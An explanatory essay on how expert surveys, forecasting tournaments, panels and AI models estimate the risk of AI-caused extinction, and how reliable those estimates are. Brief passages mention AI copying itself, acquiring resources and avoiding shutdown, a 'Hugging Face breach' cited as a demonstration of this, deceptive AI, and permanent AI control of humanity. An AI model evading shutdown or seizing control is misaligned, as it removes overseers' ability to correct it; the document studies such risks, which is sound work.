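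The best-known question concerns the chance, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer in 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

| Survey | People analysed | Date by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | Years away | Median chance of extinction or similar |
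|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

(The 2016 question was slightly different. It asked about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave human extinction as an example.)

The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of respondents say 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%. About 40% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

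A weakness of the mean is that it barely reflects how low the low answers are. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the first forecaster's estimate falls to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, another common method, would fall from 3.2% to 1%. Someone who reads that researchers put the risk at 18% therefore can't tell how many of them think it is negligible.

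### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2024, the estimated date for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, even though the answers should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

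AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't explain a gap of 56 years. The 2023 survey also found a gap, with dates of 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts doesn't know what causes it, though the definitions differ slightly. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi points out that the two dates look odd together, because they imply that machines would do everything better than people, including AI research, several generations before they could do every job.

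Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is phrased. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the event was within a given number of years. The first group's median answer was 20 years for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, but the second group's median probability of this happening within 20 years was only 30%.

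The answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that respondents made up estimates on the spot, influenced by whatever the wording brought to mind. Adamczewski combines the two 2023 questions and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter giving more than 60%. Adamczewski also finds that the earlier date, for tasks, has been reported far more often than the later one.

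The trend is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical, so a framing effect should distort every survey in roughly the same way. Researchers do seem to expect these machines sooner than they did in 2016. The largest shift, between 2022 and 2023, is a little harder to interpret because AI Impacts expanded its list of conferences and journals from two to six in 2023.

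Framing also affects the extinction question, though less. In 2023 some respondents answered a narrower version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, even though the general question includes every outcome the narrower one does, so this is another example of the conjunction fallacy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace stresses instead that the median was 5% or 10% for every version. That is fair if the claim is only that the typical answer is several per cent and not a tiny fraction of one.

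### People who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply, and they may be less worried than those who did. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) raised the same concern about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation, and noted that leading medical journals generally want a response rate of at least 60%.

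Paul Christiano replied with a rough estimate of how much this response bias could matter. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome would fall from 40% to about 20%. He thought an effect that large was implausible because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 between known groups, such as academics and people in industry. If the rates for worried and unworried researchers differed by that much, the true share would be between roughly 30% and 50%.

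The same calculation works for the 2024 survey. If s is the share of worried people among those who answered, and worried people were k times as likely to answer as others, then

true share = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

With s at 51%, the true share of worried people is 26% if they were three times as likely to respond as unworried people (k = 3), and 41% if they were 1.5 times as likely (k = 1.5). If unworried people were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond, the true share is 61%. The survey doesn't measure k. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, only about 4% of those invited would be worried in this sense. That is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

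AI Impacts has some evidence for its assumption that k is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so not many people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because of an interest in that subject.

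This answers the non-response objection well, but it also shows that people arrive at 5% whether or not they have thought about the matter. Christiano considered this a much bigger complication than non-response. He thought that typical machine learning researchers haven't considered the effects of AI very seriously and intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Another reader suggested that many respondents write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know".

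AI Impacts reports that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk, so more thought doesn't seem to make it look negligible. But people who find the risk alarming are more likely to think about it, so we can't tell what the other respondents would say if they thought about it more.

AI Impacts thinks the surveys also probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less and less in the conferences and journals it uses to find participants. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because some company researchers are very worried, but they also have money and careers at stake. The answers are also old. In December 2024 no public model could reliably do an hour of skilled software work, and the breach of Hugging Face came a year and a half later.

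### Familiarity with the arguments

If most respondents have thought little about the danger, those who know the arguments might answer differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with AI experience, about 10% of those invited. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and considers talk of catastrophe overstated. The other sees future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

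Most of the sample did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

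Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The data are consistent with this, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (a correlation of −0.23). The correlation may also arise because worried researchers are more likely to read about safety. Safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited from a single fellowship, may explain part of it too, since they made up about 9% of the sample and were far more familiar with the terms and far more worried than everyone else.

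As part of the study, Field gave each participant one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how real familiarity with the arguments would change opinions. Still, if scepticism came mostly from never having heard the arguments, one might expect opinions to have shifted more.

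### Other samples, other answers

People who work on the arguments full time know them best. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers they had invited, most of them from AI safety, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent attributed most of the risk to causes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

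People with no special expertise who attended a Harvard event on AI existential risk were even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate of the risk before the event was 50.5%.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar, any date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
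| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Almost the same as the researchers' question | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The surveys differ in date and wording, but self-selection probably explains much of the difference in their results. People who attend a talk on extinction are usually worried already, as are many who choose a career in AI safety. Ordinary AI researchers are self-selected too, since people who expect little good from AI are less likely to make a career of building it. Superforecasters, who belong to none of these groups, give much lower figures than any of them.

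The groups disagree as much about dates. The median safety leader gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defining it as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The researchers' date of 2098 is for AI able to do all occupations. The last tenth of jobs may be the hardest to automate, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 65-year gap.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study. Such studies are meant to improve on a simple poll by having experts revise their anonymous ratings after seeing everyone else's ratings and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in up to three rounds. On average they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new measures. The highest figure, 21.5%,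 was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

These numbers are about much smaller events than the researchers' 10%, though they sound worse. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm on a comparable scale to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the numbers as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely.

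Saeri and colleagues recruited the study's experts through a database they had compiled, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than other experts, especially about their own subject. Several rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings within the group, but the results still leave out the opinions of people who never joined it.

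Surveys can find much less concern about existential risk when they ask a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as prophets and hides the variety of their concerns by asking for the probability of extinction.

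The two results are compatible. Someone can think extinction 10% likely and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment as separate topics from existential risk. Together, all five come to about 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell under two headings. Their response rate was no better than AI Impacts'. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

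### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody has a list of the experts on superintelligence, so these surveys have no correct sample to aim for. The choice of whom to count as an expert, such as conference authors or safety researchers, largely determines the result. Political pollsters, by contrast, know whom they want to sample, and an election soon shows how accurate they were.

A large sample can't correct errors that researchers share. If each person's error is partly their own and partly shared with their field, averaging the 1,489 answers to the extinction questions in 2024 makes the personal part almost forty times smaller but leaves the shared part unchanged. For example, if AI researchers as a group misjudge how governments would respond to a disaster, surveying more of them won't correct the mistake. AI Impacts itself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable,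 and AI has already done some tasks sooner than its survey respondents forecast.

AI Impacts defends the surveys mainly on other grounds. The surveys show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, contrary to the reassuring claim people used to make that nobody does. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as their colleagues to answer in 2024, about a quarter of the field would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. That is too many to call a fringe, though a sceptic can still reasonably say they are wrong.

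AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Some 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Because the poll was small and its respondents were chosen differently, it can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

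## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Participants in a forecasting tournament work on the questions for weeks, explain their forecasts to one another and earn money for accuracy. Survey respondents usually spend a few minutes on each question and lose nothing if they are wrong. The largest tournament on human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

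The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others in biological risks, nuclear war, climate or long-run risks in general. The participants worked on 59 questions in four stages. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams so that the two groups could argue. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons.

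The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on effort and accuracy, and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They could use an ordinary scoring rule for questions that would resolve within a few years, but they needed another method for later dates, such as 2100, because participants could not wait that long to be paid.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

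In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other group to research the question and answer honestly, your best guess at their median is also your best guess at the truth.

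People can also win by agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who predict how many deaths pandemics will cause over a century, and who win only if their answers match. They could all enter zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

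A forecaster might also ignore a useful fact because they expect the other group to miss it. Large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In an experiment, Karger and colleagues found that people using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people using a standard scoring rule, and that both did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort. It doesn't show that a group's opinion about the distant future is right, because the experiment had to use questions whose answers the researchers could check. If most forecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the mistake. Someone who puts a risk at 20% but expects the other group to say 1% will score best by entering 1%.

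The 2022 tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted other people best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is a weak reason to trust the lower estimates, because the superforecasters had better scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community, and many of them have been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

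### What the participants predicted

The tournament counted it as extinction if AI reduced the population below 5,000. These are the medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate by 2100, and 200 times by 2030. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median estimate of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

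Disagreements within each group were much larger than the gap between the medians. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all the AI experts gave answers between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Saying that "superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" therefore leaves out how widely their estimates varied.

Some participants were unimpressed by their colleagues. One remembered a teammate who thought that humanity could end only if God decided to end it. Another saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many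 people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

The organisers also gave everyone a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. People without a firm opinion might well have stayed close to 5%, so the 3% median may partly reflect those earlier estimates.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the risk of extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% without the assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' for 2100 without the assumption, but just over twice theirs for 2200 with it. This comparison is rough because the survey used a looser definition of extinction and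 didn't require AI to be the cause.

### Why few people changed their minds

The groups argued for months and could earn money for persuading people, but they hardly changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format. They had to discuss difficult subjects in comment threads, often waited over a week for a reply, and spread their attention over dozens of questions. One superforecaster who was worried about AI said that many others saw recent progress as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that it was hard to get them to look closely enough to see why this time was different.

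Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms their opinion when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

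This fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable. Someone who believes that should make ordinary forecasts about next year and extreme ones about 2100. We can't decide between the two explanations by comparing forecasters' short-run accuracy, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

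### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project with more discussion that the institute then ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote to each other on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

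| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of this small change in estimates came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could describe each other's arguments well, so their remaining disagreement wasn't due to misunderstanding.

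The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion for a million years. Billions of people living comfortably under permanent AI control wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a collapse. But the definition explains only part of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

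The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250. To measure how useful a crux is, each person estimates the probability of a yes and what they would think the risk was after each answer. For example, a worried person who puts the risk at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of a yes, and expect to move to 6.2% if the answer is yes and 29.7% if it is no. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, as it should be if the person's estimates are consistent. For the same reason, someone who was sure that the next few years would prove the sceptics right should already agree with them.

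One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be less worried if it did not. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Hugging Face breach was a related demonstration, and it would be interesting to know how many of the sceptics it made more worried.

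The groups also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and examples of AI seeking power. Faster economic growth and better scores on many capability tests would not have changed either group's views much. One of the most informative questions for both was whether people they respected would change their minds. Relying on respected people may be sensible if they would change their minds only for good reasons, but it could also keep a whole group in error.

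The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

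These dates reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics thought that it usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast. Because the groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence, more evidence about AI won't easily resolve their dispute. They differed less about what to do, because several sceptics considered even a 1% risk far too high.

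### A panel that answers repeatedly

A tournament records opinions once, and those collected in 2022 predate ChatGPT. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the same people answer new questions every month. The panel includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In May and June 2026, its members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

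| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The conditional forecasts let a reader separate the experts' views about speed from their views about danger. If one person had given all these answers and only these two scenarios were possible, the figures for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. A reader who thought rapid progress 90% likely could keep the experts' views about danger and get 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1%, or 4.6%. These results are approximate because the medians come from many people and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

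The last row also shows that the median expert disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about more than timing. Even if AI equals the best humans by 2030, this expert gives a 90% chance that no AI catastrophe will happen this century. The panel's experts gave a median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. One might expect four years of rapid progress to raise the figure, so the difference probably has more to do with whom the institute invited.

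Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because rapid progress may be more likely in a world with weak regulation and fierce competition, which could be dangerous in themselves. Karger and colleagues give a similar example from the pandemic. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still predict more deaths if a government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. To estimate the effect of a policy, the researchers would ask forecasters to imagine that a government adopts it immediately and that nothing else changes at first.

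The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimistic and pessimistic experts thought rapid AI progress would leave society less time to adapt, which is a reason to think speed itself matters. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this large to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

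The panel had forecast the arrival of AGI a few weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote gives a different version, in which AI outperforms the top human on the vast majority of such tasks.)

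The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Since there is a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In 2022, only about a fifth of the superforecasters in the tournament expected Nick Bostrom to declare by 2050 that AGI existed. The questions differ, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do.

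### Forecasters made of software

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Some questions are about data such as share prices and interest rates. Others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about a one-off event. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had passed the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

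Good Judgment, which has an interest because it sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024. It added that they had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. The newest AI systems also answered different questions from the humans, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

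A more serious objection is that a system can score well by copying market forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when GPT-4.5 was given market forecasts in its prompt, its answers had a 0.994 correlation with them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, nobody clearly had, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

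The forecasting site Metaculus avoids outdated comparisons by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, with the people's answers hidden from the AI systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* found that ten professional forecasters were only slightly ahead of the ten best systems in early 2026, after a large lead in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question by summer. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

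AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months, but they may not do as well on rarer and more distant events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025, they did much worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually.

### Asking AI about the danger from AI

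On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that publishes the median of four leading models' regularly updated forecasts about catastrophes. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the human experts' forecasts. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

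The system's models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue and update their answers whenever there is news. They also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months. When each model assumed a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

These forecasts should change people's minds only if they add evidence people don't already have. The models learned from human writing, which includes expert surveys, earlier tournaments and many arguments about AI risk. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found that on market questions, models added close to zero information to the price, and that this amount hadn't grown over two years of larger models. Human extinction has no reliable market price for models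 to copy, but they could copy the many published estimates.

As with surveys, a larger sample won't remove mistakes that the models share. When n forecasts have equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error of their average is smaller than that of a single forecast by a factor of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With four independent models (ρ = 0), the error halves. If ρ is 0.8, it shrinks by only 8%, and even a million models would reduce it by less than 11%. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because none of the long-range ones has resolved.

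Human experts aren't independent of each other either. They read the same papers, and the tournament's organisers gave everyone the same list of estimates. The models also don't seem to be repeating a single number from their training. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from the same company, yet if the median is 6% and the highest answer is 7.5%, Fable's answer must be at least 4.5%, three times Opus's. But this disagreement doesn't show that either model has found new evidence. The gap between the models and the human panel may also be partly due to timing, since the Hugging Face breach became public after the panel answered and before the models did.

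Researchers could test whether the models' estimates are independent of human opinion by training a model on text with the discussion of AI risk removed, giving it the facts about current systems, and checking whether its estimate is still about 6%. Until someone does this, the estimates are best treated as a quick summary of human opinion drawn from a large body of text. The summary may not be neutral, because the models are trained by the companies whose products might cause the catastrophe. If a company trained its model to sound more cautious or more reassuring about AI, the model's forecast could change without any change in the evidence.

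## How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, but the dates given in many forecasts of AI progress have passed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates were similar to those given by non-experts and by earlier predictors who had been wrong. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

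Critics still use this finding against expert surveys. The news site BreezyScroll, apparently referring to Armstrong and Sotala's work, mentions 2012 research showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. That slightly overstates the result. Armstrong and Sotala could show that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, but not that all of them were wrong, because many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived in 2012.

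Later forecasts could be scored within a year or two. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Forecasters underestimated progress on both, and again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters made the largest errors, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

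AI researchers also underestimated how close some abilities were. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they told AI Impacts that AI was still years away from writing a high school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

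| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results in the table were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A typical single result is only about three times as likely under the experts' probabilities.

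Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

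Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, about the distance between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

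However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

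Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted estimates of AI risk to prefer the superforecasters' estimates to those of the AI experts. They cited earlier research in which domain experts made worse forecasts than trained forecasters. The tournament results give little support to that advice, because the experts were as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate about AI.

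### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and compared each group's median estimates of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' short-range accuracy therefore gives us no reason to prefer a low estimate of extinction risk or a high one.

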